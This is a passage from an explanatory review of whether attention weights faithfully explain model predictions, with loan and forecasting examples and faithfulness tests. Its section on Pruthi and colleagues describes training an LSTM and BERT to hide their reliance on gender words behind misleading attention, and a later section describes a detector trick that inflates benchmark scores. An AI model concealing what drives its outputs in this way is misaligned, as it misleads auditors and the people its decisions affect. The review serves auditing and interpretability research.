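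Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder could reach only two words to either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. In models without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient or better, but these models were less accurate. Among models with attention over words, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on question topics and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon ratings.

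Serrano and Smith counted only changes in the winning class. An item could strongly affect the other classes, or halve the model's confidence, without affecting the count. They also warn that the count would mean little in a task such as translation, which has so many possible outputs that removing almost any item could change the result.

### Weights trained to mislead

The model itself produced none of the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found and none of the zeros that Serrano and Smith inserted. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) object in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that no user would ever see such weights. They trained models that produce misleading weights themselves.

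Their method chooses a set of "impermissible" inputs, such as words that reveal a person's gender, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢmᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 for an impermissible word and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total attention on impermissible words. The penalty is 0.69λ if that total is 0.5 and 0.01λ if it is 0.01. Training with the penalty pushes down attention on those words but does not stop the model from using them.

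One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of attention on gender words.

| Model | Gender words removed | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
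| Attention directly on words | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (under 0.001%) |

The penalised models kept the extra accuracy that gender provides while giving gender words almost no attention. In a task built entirely around pronouns, an LSTM identified the gender of a biography's subject with 63.3% accuracy without the pronouns and 100% with them. With the penalty, accuracy remained at 100%, while the attention on pronouns fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of one per cent. The method failed for the two smaller models in a film-review task with irrelevant sentences added, where they lost much of their accuracy and only BERT kept it.

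The models used the pronouns in different ways despite giving them small attention weights. The LSTM carried the information into neighbouring states before the attention layer, so it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly when Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training. The model with attention directly on words had instead learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights. A weight of 0.01 on an effect of 100 adds as much to the score as a weight of 0.5 on an effect of 2. With the pronouns' weights at zero, this model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

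Showing contributions would expose the enlarged vectors, since a weight of 0.01 times a value of 100 gives a contribution of 1. It would not expose the LSTM, because the states with large contributions would belong to innocent-looking words. Even in RETAIN, a forbidden input could affect the output by changing the weights on the other inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses the applicant's sex should therefore change that field and rerun the model.

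Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that produce an output at every step. On English-to-German translation, the penalty reduced the attention on the corresponding English words from 20.6% to 7.0%. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the attention to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, compared with 14.9 for a model without attention. In simple copying and reordering tasks, some of the manipulated weights pointed one or two positions away from the correct word. A similar error in a process model would highlight the event next to the one that mattered.

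They then showed three graduate students highlights from the occupation models, with 50 examples from each of three attention schemes. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none of those with the penalised weights, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate. The students also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the ordinary weights 3.00 and the penalised weights 2.67. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary received 1.00, because they usually fell on a single uninformative word.

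Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be deceived. But they agreed almost perfectly, because the penalised model still highlighted words such as "medicine", which are sensible evidence about an occupation. A bank that bought such a model could not discover the problem by checking whether the highlights looked reasonable.

The occupation model trained without the penalty gave half its attention to gender words, which made its bias visible, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive weights. Pruthi and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that anyone relying on the weights needs to know what objective the model was trained on.

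### Must an explanation be the only one possible?

Jain and Wallace require that very different attention weights not lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about what faithfulness requires. Jain and Wallace assume that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Under that assumption, a counterexample has to be another working model, so they trained one.

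Neither assumption is obviously true. Two models could make identical loan decisions, one using missed payments and the other using a credit score that already reflects them. Their highlights would differ, but each set could correctly show what its model used.

Uniqueness is too strict a requirement for a record of what the model calculated, since the loan model did use weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 even though other weights would have given the same score. It is more reasonable to require it for a claim that the model refused a loan because it attended to a particular event. If the model could have attended elsewhere and still refused the loan, its attention to that event did not determine the refusal. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept much of this, writing that their adversaries should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights.

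### Must it be causal?

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that observing attention without changing anything gives only correlational evidence. It describes early experiments in which researchers disabled single attention heads. Some heads with large weights on adjacent words were among the least important, while heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

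Grimsley and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, think the causal question is the wrong one to ask about attention weights. They argue that the weights alone cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. They suggest other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones.

Their argument applies more to changing the weights than to changing the inputs. Replacing a credit score and rerunning the whole model is a clear intervention, and nobody has to isolate the attention layer to interpret the result. The result answers the clerk's question directly, and the weights only help in choosing which input to change first.

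### Is faithfulness a matter of degree?

Most of these experiments were designed to find cases where attention fails as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because they expect every explanation to fail somewhere. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is, and the diabetes model illustrates why. Its attention weights were much more informative when it predicted the disease than when it did not.

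*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as a matter of degree. An attribution is faithful for a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those changes to within that tolerance. In the loan case, the contributions predicted that removing the missed payment would lower the score by 0.40, and it fell by 0.42. For the registration, they predicted a fall of 0.12, but the score rose by 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.05, the explanation is faithful about the missed payment and unfaithful about the registration.

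The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the changed inputs or states. Ordinary training doesn't prepare models for shuffled attention, which is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Likewise, deleting events from a loan file is a fair test only if the model was trained on files with missing events.

### What carries over from the text models

How much the attention weights can change without changing the output depends on the number of items and outputs. In a model that approves or refuses a loan from twelve events, the weights can change in ten independent ways without changing the score. When a model predicts one of 23 activities, keeping all its probabilities exactly the same imposes 22 equations, and twelve weights that must also sum to one will generally have no second solution. Many other sets of weights could still keep the same activity ranked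 first. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a similar effect in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the weights disturbed the question-answering model for CNN articles more than the two-class models.

Whether attention weights explain a model's reasoning also depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention over a single text acts much like a gate that scales each state, and that its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. Changing the learned weights hurt performance much more in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention. A process model that reads one case and returns one label resembles the single-text models, while one that generates a series of steps, with a new query at each step, is closer to translation, where the weights are more likely to be informative.

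The weak agreement with gradients is the result most closely tied to recurrent networks, since agreement improved sharply in models that kept the words separate. It may not hold for a transformer or for a model like RETAIN, whose weights multiply the inputs directly. Pruthi and colleagues' result is more general. They misled readers with an LSTM but produced the same kind of weights in BERT and in a model with no recurrence. Weights can mislead in this way in any model that can use an input through a route the displayed weights leave out.

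### Attention compared with other attributions

Later theoretical work has mostly confirmed that raw attention weights lack properties that other attributions have. Bibal and colleagues report a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) that attention weights are not Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative, and they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

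*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly compares attention with relevance propagation, the family of methods that XNAP uses. Unlike attention alone, relevance propagation preserves the total score from layer to layer. The taxonomy also describes attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers in a transformer by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2. A contains one layer's weights, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that bypasses attention.

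Suppose that in the first layer, position 2 has a weight of 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on position 1. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these into 0.7 and 0.3. In the second layer, its weights of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on position 1 become 0.9 and 0.1. If position 1 attends only to itself, its rollout share in the final vector at position 2 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, compared with a weight of 0.2 in the last layer alone. Rollout therefore accounts for some of the mixing between layers. But its shares have no sign and don't include the values that the weights multiply, so they still wouldn't show whether a payslip counted for or against a loan.

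Lopardo and colleagues compare the methods mathematically, conclude that gradient methods and LIME give more insight than attention weights, and recommend post-hoc methods. *Attention is not Explanation* is more cautious about gradients because they too can be hard to interpret in a nonlinear network. Bibal and colleagues add that researchers often treat gradients or LIME as the correct answer when judging attention, even though both can mislead.

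*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends a more limited use of attention weights, as part of an explanation when the goal is "architectural faithfulness". One of its methods calculates Shapley values from the weights. This is reasonable if the user wants to know how the attention layers combined their items, but the values do not measure how the output would respond to a change in a loan file.

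## How to test whether a highlight is faithful

A tester can check a highlight by changing what the model receives and measuring how the prediction responds. The procedure has six steps:

1. State what the highlight claims about the inputs it marks.
2. Decide whether to remove an input or only its attention weight.
3. Choose what to put in place of a removed input.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves without the highlighted inputs, and how far it moves with only those inputs.
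5. Compare the results with random highlights, equal attention weights and a post-hoc method.
6. Repeat the test over several training runs and over the different steps of the task.

### What the highlight claims

When a screen highlights a missed payment beside a refusal, the clerk could take it to mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, or that it moved the score towards refusal. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a model refuses only applicants who have both a missed payment and a low income. For such an applicant, the refusal depended on the missed payment, but the missed payment alone was not enough.

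Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depended on the highlighted inputs, and sufficiency tests whether those inputs were enough to produce it. The signed change in the output tests the direction of their effect. The tester should choose the measure before seeing any results, because different measures can favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such disagreement between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity, which suits explanations that give each input an amount, compares the change in output that those amounts predict with the change that actually occurs.

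Checking that the contributions add up to the score cannot replace these tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to make contributions add up pass this check automatically. RETAIN's contributions also pass, but in the earlier loan case they wrongly predicted the effect of removing an event.

### Removing an input or its attention weight

The tester can remove an event from the case and rerun the whole model or, as Serrano and Smith did, leave the event in place and set its attention weight to zero. Removing the event shows whether the prediction depended on it at all, while setting the weight to zero shows only whether the prediction depended on what the attention layer took from that position.

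The two tests can give opposite results. Pruthi and colleagues trained an LSTM that still used pronouns whose attention weights were zero, because the neighbouring states carried the information. A tester who changed only the weights would have concluded that the pronouns did not matter.

A clerk wants to know which events affected the prediction, so the main test should remove events from the input. Changing the attention weights as well can help an engineer trace how information reaches the output. If removing an event changes the prediction but setting its weight to zero does not, the event's information reaches the output without passing through that weight.

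The phrase "attention mask" can refer to either kind of removal. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses it for a setting that stops a transformer from attending to a word at all, which is close to deleting the word. In a recurrent model with one attention layer, masking a word in that layer leaves the word's information in the surrounding states.

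### Choosing a replacement that leaves a realistic case

Deleting events can change more than the tester intends. To measure sufficiency for a missed payment, the tester might delete every other event, leaving a next-activity model with a one-event case. In the training data, a one-event case meant that the application had just arrived, so the model may predict an early activity for that reason alone. Keeping the other events but replacing their contents avoids this problem. Related events have to change together so that the case is still possible.

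Zero is often a poor replacement for a number. A model may treat a credit score of zero as a terrible score, so "removing" the applicant's real score this way could make a refusal more likely. It is usually better to draw replacement values from other cases and average the results. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define the importance of input i along these lines:

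importance of i = ∫ ℓ(y*, f(xᵢ)) p(xᵢ) dxᵢ

Here y* is the original prediction, f(xᵢ) is the prediction when only input i changes, ℓ measures the difference between these predictions, and p(xᵢ) is how often each replacement value occurs. If replacing an applicant's credit score with those of four other applicants gives refusal probabilities of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, the average refusal probability without the applicant's own score is 0.30.

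The tester can draw these values from all applicants or only from applicants who resemble this one in other respects. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe explanations from the first method as true to the model and those from the second as true to the data. Suppose the model uses a surgeon's income but not her occupation. If the tester draws incomes from other surgeons, they will be close to hers, so the prediction will barely change even though it depends entirely on income. Drawing from all applicants will reveal the dependence but create some unlikely combinations of values. It is still the better method for finding out which fields a model uses, as long as the tester discards impossible cases.

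In a forecast, a zero might wrongly indicate that sales or electricity demand had stopped. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, instead reset a deleted value to the usual seasonal pattern:

replacement at time t = μ + σQ(t)

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the series over the input window, and Q(t) is the typical value for that time of day on a standardised scale. If the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 20 and Q is 1.5 at eight in the morning, the replacement is 130. For forecasters with no seasonal pattern, they use the mean.

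Many forecasting models standardise each window before processing it. Zheng and colleagues also keep the window's mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) at their original values during the test. Otherwise, if the window contains 10, 12, 8 and 50, replacing the 50 with 10 would lower the mean from 20 to 10 and change the standardised values for all four dates. Keeping μ and σ fixed isolates the highlighted date's direct effect, but leaves out any influence the date had by changing them. A tester who wants the date's total effect would need to recalculate both.

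Even a sensible replacement may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If a tester replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data, the model's output depends largely on the random starting values and other training settings, and so does any explanation based on that output.

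Researchers compared five ways of removing words from text by applying each to the same random words and measuring the loss of accuracy, with ten training runs per condition. Mask symbols and attention masks reduced accuracy the least. Setting the word's vector to zero reduced it by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol did.

Training the model on incomplete inputs was a more effective remedy. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. A builder has to make this change before deployment, because a separately trained copy may rely on different inputs than the model the clerks use.

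### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text data sets and defined the two measures as

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here x is the full input, r is the highlighted part, and p is the probability of the class the model predicted from the full input. The tester measures the probability of that same class even if another becomes more likely after part of the input is removed. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better.

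Suppose a model gives "decline" a probability of 0.80. The registration of the application has the largest attention weight, and a missed payment has a much smaller one.

| Highlighted event | Probability without it | Probability with only this event | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application registered | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Missed payment found | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

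The missed payment is the better explanation on both measures. Removing it makes a refusal unlikely, and the missed payment alone nearly reproduces the original prediction. Removing the registration barely lowers the model's confidence in refusing, and the registration alone gives a probability of refusal below one half.

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a single score, 0.44 for the missed payment and −0.30 for the registration. The original probability cancels, so this score equals the probability with only the highlighted event minus the probability without it. The separate values are still useful. Suppose a model requires both a missed payment and a low income, so that removing either lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, and either one alone also gives 0.20. Both measures are then 0.60, which correctly shows that the highlighted event was necessary but not enough.

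Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the highlight makes the model more confident. It cannot exceed the original probability, so 0.50 is large when that probability is 0.80. Probabilities near 1 can hide large effects. If a model converts a score of 6 to a probability of 0.998, halving the score still leaves 0.953, and comprehensiveness is only about 0.05. The tester should therefore also record the change in the score before the model converts it to a probability.

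When software acts on its most likely prediction, a test should also measure whether a removal changes the action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores highlights this way, giving a removal 1 if it changes the predicted class and 0 if it does not. This score is easy to interpret but discards information, since a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.80 to 0.51 in a two-way choice counts as no effect.

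For a forecast, the tester can measure how much the predicted values change. Zheng and colleagues divide this change by the change when every maskable input is replaced. If replacing every maskable input changes a sales forecast by 10, removing the highlighted dates changes it by 8, and keeping only those dates changes it by 1, then comprehensiveness is 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.1.

Attention produces a ranking, so the tester must decide how many inputs to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues average the measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10% to 50% in steps of ten, so its averages are not directly comparable with theirs. Percentages also work badly for a case with twelve events, where 5% is less than one event. A process tester should report the results for one, two and three events, and always include the number of highlighted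 events that the clerk will see.

Metric names and signs vary between papers too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity", and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

### Comparing the highlight with alternatives

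A comprehensiveness of 0.13 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some models change their predictions when almost any text is removed, while others barely change them whatever is removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compared attention with LIME and with random rankings, averaging the random results over ten runs. Each table cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Task | Attention | LIME | Random |
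|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
| Checking claims against a text | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

Attention was clearly better than chance on the film reviews, almost no better than chance for checking claims, and worse than chance on sufficiency for the pairs of sentences. Agreement with people is a different test from faithfulness. On the film reviews, attention matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, but LIME's highlights had higher comprehensiveness.

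Random highlights must be the same size as the highlight under test, because removing three events usually has a larger effect than removing one. Even then, one document may contain much more information than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests can unfairly penalise methods that lose different amounts of information, and adjusts its scores for the expected loss. In a loan case, a simpler precaution is to compare events with a similar number of fields.

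With short cases, the tester can try every highlight instead of a random sample. Twelve events contain 66 pairs, so 132 extra runs give both measures for every pair and show where the attention highlight ranks among them. A year of daily prices has too many combinations to try them all, but a limited search still helps. Hase and colleagues scored random sets of words, with a limit of about 1,000 model runs per explanation, and kept the best set. On sufficiency, this beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, so a highlight that matches LIME may still be far from the best one.

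LIME also has an advantage in these tests because it chooses words by observing how the model responds to removals, and the tests score the same kind of response. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the tester should run LIME on the same model and try several ways of replacing the removed words. A highlight chosen for having the best score also needs to be checked with a different replacement.

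Equal attention weights rank no event above another, so using them to choose a highlight is no different from choosing at random. They are more useful in Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining comparison, which shows whether the model needs its learned weights.

### Repeating the test

Retraining the same design from different random starting values can produce a model that relies on different inputs. If the average comprehensiveness over many cases is 0.50, 0.12 and 0.46 in three training runs, the design does not reliably produce faithful highlights, although the first model's highlights may be faithful. A bank should test the particular model it deploys and use the other runs to judge whether its next retraining is likely to work as well. Hase and colleagues trained ten models per data set and calculated margins of error by resampling both the models and the test examples.

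Testers should report results separately for different kinds of steps. If nine routine steps each have a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and the decision to refuse has 0.05, the average of 0.545 hides the failure at the most important step. Steps in the same case also share events, so they are not independent evidence, and testers should resample whole cases when calculating a margin of error.

### High scores from unrealistic inputs

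Hsia and colleagues showed that these measures can fail badly when the altered inputs are easy to recognise. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words or had those words removed, and put it in front of an ordinary classifier. The system classified complete texts as usual, but it assigned the predicted class full confidence when given only the highlighted words and zero confidence when those words were removed.

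This changed neither the predictions nor the highlights on complete film reviews, but it raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, and even that of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65. A vendor could therefore raise a model's scores without improving the predictions or highlights that a clerk sees.

Ordinary models have no detector for altered inputs, but they can still respond oddly to incomplete ones. When Hase and colleagues trained models on incomplete texts, the comprehensiveness of the highlights found by random search fell by up to 24 points. Ordinary models had scored higher partly because unfamiliar inputs easily pushed their confidence to an extreme. A tester can check the replacement method by training a classifier to separate altered cases from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the replacements are not realistic enough.

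### Inputs that stand in for one another

Suppose an application contains a missed payment and a low credit score that already reflects it. Removing either one lowers the refusal probability from 0.80 to 0.78, but removing both lowers it to 0.20. Each has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, which would suggest that neither mattered. If the probability also stays near 0.80 when only one of the two is kept as input, comprehensiveness is low because they duplicate each other. The tester should then remove related inputs as a group.

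Such overlaps can also make the results uneven as a highlight grows. *CID* (2025), which tests explanations on medical data, notes that the predicted probability may rise and fall as more features change, because of correlations, interactions or a nonlinear model. Testing only one highlight size could therefore give an unusually high or low result.

Artificial data can test whether a highlight distinguishes a cause from its copy. Zheng and colleagues inserted a short pulse that affected the future values of a series, then added a weaker, noisy copy elsewhere in the series. They counted only the original pulse as correct. But a model may use the copy, since it also helps predict the future values, and Zheng and colleagues think one of the forecasters they compared did so. Highlighting the copy would then be faithful to the model, even though it counts as an error in this test.

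### Highlights that exclude nothing

A highlight that covers the whole input has perfect sufficiency, since keeping only the highlighted part changes nothing. Its comprehensiveness is also as high as removing the whole input can make it. When Zheng and colleagues removed the limit on highlight size from their forecaster, it selected every input and scored a perfect 1.0, a result they call vacuous.

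Scores should therefore appear beside the share of the input that the highlight covers. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez suggest measuring the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that must be held fixed to keep the expected change in the prediction below a chosen tolerance while the other inputs vary. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. If fixing the top event leaves a change of 0.35, the top two leave 0.20 and the top three leave 0.04, the smallest number is three. An attention ranking that needs nine of the twelve events to get below the tolerance does not give the clerk a useful highlight, even if the nine events are faithful.

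### The faithfulness violation test

A highlight can identify an influential input but give the wrong direction for its effect, and some tests cannot detect this error. One of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's measures compares the absolute size of each attribution with the expected change in the prediction, so reversing every sign leaves the result the same. Comprehensiveness does become negative when removing the highlighted input raises the model's confidence, but averaging over larger highlights and many cases can hide this.

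*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* checks the direction of the top-ranked input. The test selects the input x* whose explanation weight w has the largest absolute value, then measures the change in confidence after its removal:

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*)

A violation occurs when w × ΔC is negative. Suppose a payslip has an attention weight of 0.6, and removing it raises the probability of a refusal from 0.80 to 0.88. ΔC is then −0.08 and w × ΔC is −0.048, so the highlight marks evidence against refusal as a reason for it.

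The experiments covered nine data sets of text and pictures. Each rate below is the share of predictions with a violation, averaged over models and data sets.

| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores. Part of the difference between the columns may come from the task, because both transformers answered questions about pictures, while the simpler models also handled text. But adding layers to the simpler models increased violations on two sets of reviews, which suggests that depth also contributes.

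Multiplying attention by its gradient gives the weight a sign and also changes which input ranks first. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign lowered the rate to 16%, by only its size to 15%, and by the full gradient to 2%. The improvement therefore seems to come both from ranking a more influential input first and from showing the direction of its influence.

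The standard measures mostly missed these errors. In one of the transformers, raw attention had very similar sufficiency scores in samples with no violations and samples made up entirely of violations. A builder should therefore run the sign test separately.

Its rates are averages over three kinds of removal: deleting the input, replacing it with a mask symbol or zeros, and setting its attention weight to zero. They therefore mix dependence on an input with dependence on its weight. The test also checks only one input, so if a system highlights three events, the tester should check the sign of each. For next-activity prediction, the tester should repeat the check for the main alternatives to the predicted activity.

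### Testing one step, then the whole run

Suppose a model handles a loan application in several steps. After reading a low credit score, it outputs a request for a guarantor, which is added to its input. At the final step, it gives "decline" a probability of 0.80 and highlights the guarantor request. A clerk might ask what the final prediction depended on, given the earlier steps, or how the application would have turned out with a different credit score.

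To test the final step, the tester keeps all earlier events and predictions fixed and changes one input for that step alone. Replacing the credit score might lower the probability of declining only to 0.74, while replacing the guarantor request lowers it to 0.35. A highlight on the request is then faithful for this step, because the prediction depends much more on the request than on the score.

To test the whole run, the tester changes the credit score before the first step that uses it and reruns the model from that step. With a typical score, the run might include no request for a guarantor and end with a refusal probability of 0.25.

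| Change | Earlier steps | Final probability of "decline" | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Held fixed | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Guarantor request | Held fixed, apart from the request | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Credit score | Predicted again | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Most of the credit score's influence came through the earlier decision to ask for a guarantor. The highlight on the final step was faithful, but it could not show this. The separate falls of 0.06 and 0.45 don't have to add up to 0.55, because the effect of asking for a guarantor may depend on the credit score.

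Holding the earlier steps fixed can create an unusual case, such as an applicant with a good credit score whom the bank has asked for a guarantor. Rerunning the steps makes such combinations less likely, but the tester then needs to know how customers would have responded, and the event log contains no replies to letters the bank never sent. The tester must either use a simulator, like the one Yaacov and colleagues used, or stop the rerun at the first step that depends on an unknown response.

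The changed run may also have a different number of steps, so comparing step five of one run with step five of the other can be meaningless. It is better to compare the final outcomes and record the first step where the runs diverge. If the model samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, even runs with identical inputs can differ. The tester should then run both versions many times and check whether their outcomes differ by more than those of repeated runs of the unchanged version.

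The same distinction applies to a forecasting model that uses its own predictions as input. Suppose replacing December's sales lowers the January forecast from 100 to 90. If the tester keeps January at 100 in the input, the February forecast might fall only from 105 to 104. If the model uses its new January forecast, February might fall to 97. The drop of 1 tests a highlight on December in the February calculation, while the drop of 8 shows how much the February forecast depended on December in total, including through January. A model that computes all the months in one pass has no earlier predictions to hold fixed, so changing one input shows its effect on every month at once.

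## What the tests find in forecasting models

Researchers have recently begun running these tests on forecasting models, mostly with electricity and weather data. Attention usually scores poorly, although a correct explanation would also score poorly on some of the tests.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer's own explanations

The Temporal Fusion Transformer computes one set of weights over variables and another over time points. To test these weights, Zheng and colleagues trained the network on three data sets. Two contain the oil temperature and load of electricity transformers in China, recorded hourly in one and every 15 minutes in the other. The third contains 21 weather measurements from a station in Germany. The network took 96 time points as input and predicted the next 96.

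The test needs a single ranking of the inputs, so Zheng and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights. If 2 p.m. yesterday had an attention weight of 0.05, and temperature had a variable weight of 0.4 at that hour, the importance of that temperature reading was 0.02. Before multiplying, they averaged the attention over the heads and over all 96 forecast steps, so an hour that mattered only for the next few predictions could rank low. After ranking the inputs, they highlighted about 14% to 20% of them, depending on the data set.

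The table shows the results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. The score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and the last column gives the score of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster.

| Data set | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Score | DLinear's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer, hourly | 0.798 | 2.276 | −1.478 | 0.387 |
| Electricity transformer, every 15 minutes | 0.565 | 0.912 | −0.347 | 0.521 |
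| Weather | 0.646 | 0.226 | 0.420 | 0.838 |

The hourly forecast depended on the highlighted inputs, since replacing them moved it 80% as far as replacing every input did. Yet the hourly score was −1.478, lower than the −1 for a completely irrelevant highlight. Such a highlight scores −1 because removing it changes nothing and keeping only it is as bad as keeping nothing. The hourly score is lower because of sufficiency, as the forecast with only the highlighted inputs ended up more than twice as far from the original as the forecast with no real inputs.

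Unfamiliar inputs may be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues replaced the missing values with the mean of the window, so the network received flat lines interrupted by short stretches of real data. An electrical load that stays at its average for two days and then jumps for three hours could lead the network to predict more jumps. They also tested their own rival model, which learned to forecast from incomplete inputs and had a sufficiency score between 0.85 and 0.95. That training probably raised the score, regardless of how good the model's highlights were.

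Another reason for caution is that a low score can mean a model's forecasts have no short explanation. Each DLinear forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so its explanation is exact, but DLinear scored only 0.387 on the hourly data. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to influence spread across the whole window, which no small highlight could capture. An analyst would want to know this, because any ten highlighted hours would leave out much of what produced the forecast.

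The version of the Temporal Fusion Transformer in this test also lacked the original's fixed facts, inputs known in advance, and low and high forecasts. Zheng and colleagues appear to have scored random highlights only on their own model, so we can't tell from their figures whether the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights do better than chance. A fairer test would train the network on incomplete windows and score random highlights on that same network.

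### Artificial series with known answers

Artificial data avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the tester doesn't have to remove anything. Besides the series with a pulse and its noisy copy, Zheng and colleagues generated series with a pulse alone and series with a gradual ramp. They measured how often an explanation ranked a point in the pulse or ramp above an irrelevant point, which a random ranking does about half the time.

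The Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights ranked the right point higher 55% of the time for pulses, 49% when the series also contained a noisy copy of the pulse, and 52% for ramps. The rival model, by Zheng and colleagues, reached 91%, 88% and 69%. They designed these series around the same assumptions as their model, with a fixed daily cycle and a few unusual events. If the Temporal Fusion Transformer never learned to use the pulses, low weights on them could be faithful.

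In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) used a task that the network did learn. They simulated electricity demand with daily, weekly and yearly cycles, holidays, a variable that scaled the demand, and two variables of pure noise. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's forecast error was 0.059, the same as an ordinary transformer's. To find the correct importance of each variable, they applied SHAP to the formula that generated the data.

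The network's variable weights did not resemble the correct values. It produces separate weights for past and future inputs, and no linear combination of the two sets matched the correct values either. It also gave weight to the noise variables, though this is partly unavoidable because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

This is stronger evidence against the variable weights, because poor forecasting can't explain the mismatch. Still, an accurate network could, for example, infer the hour from the pattern of past demand and give little weight to the time input, even though the formula uses it. Hertel and colleagues were also presenting a competing model, whose explanations came closest to the correct values. Attention was not the only method that failed, since two standard ways of estimating SHAP values for the ordinary transformer misjudged important variables.

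### Attention and the timing of a peak

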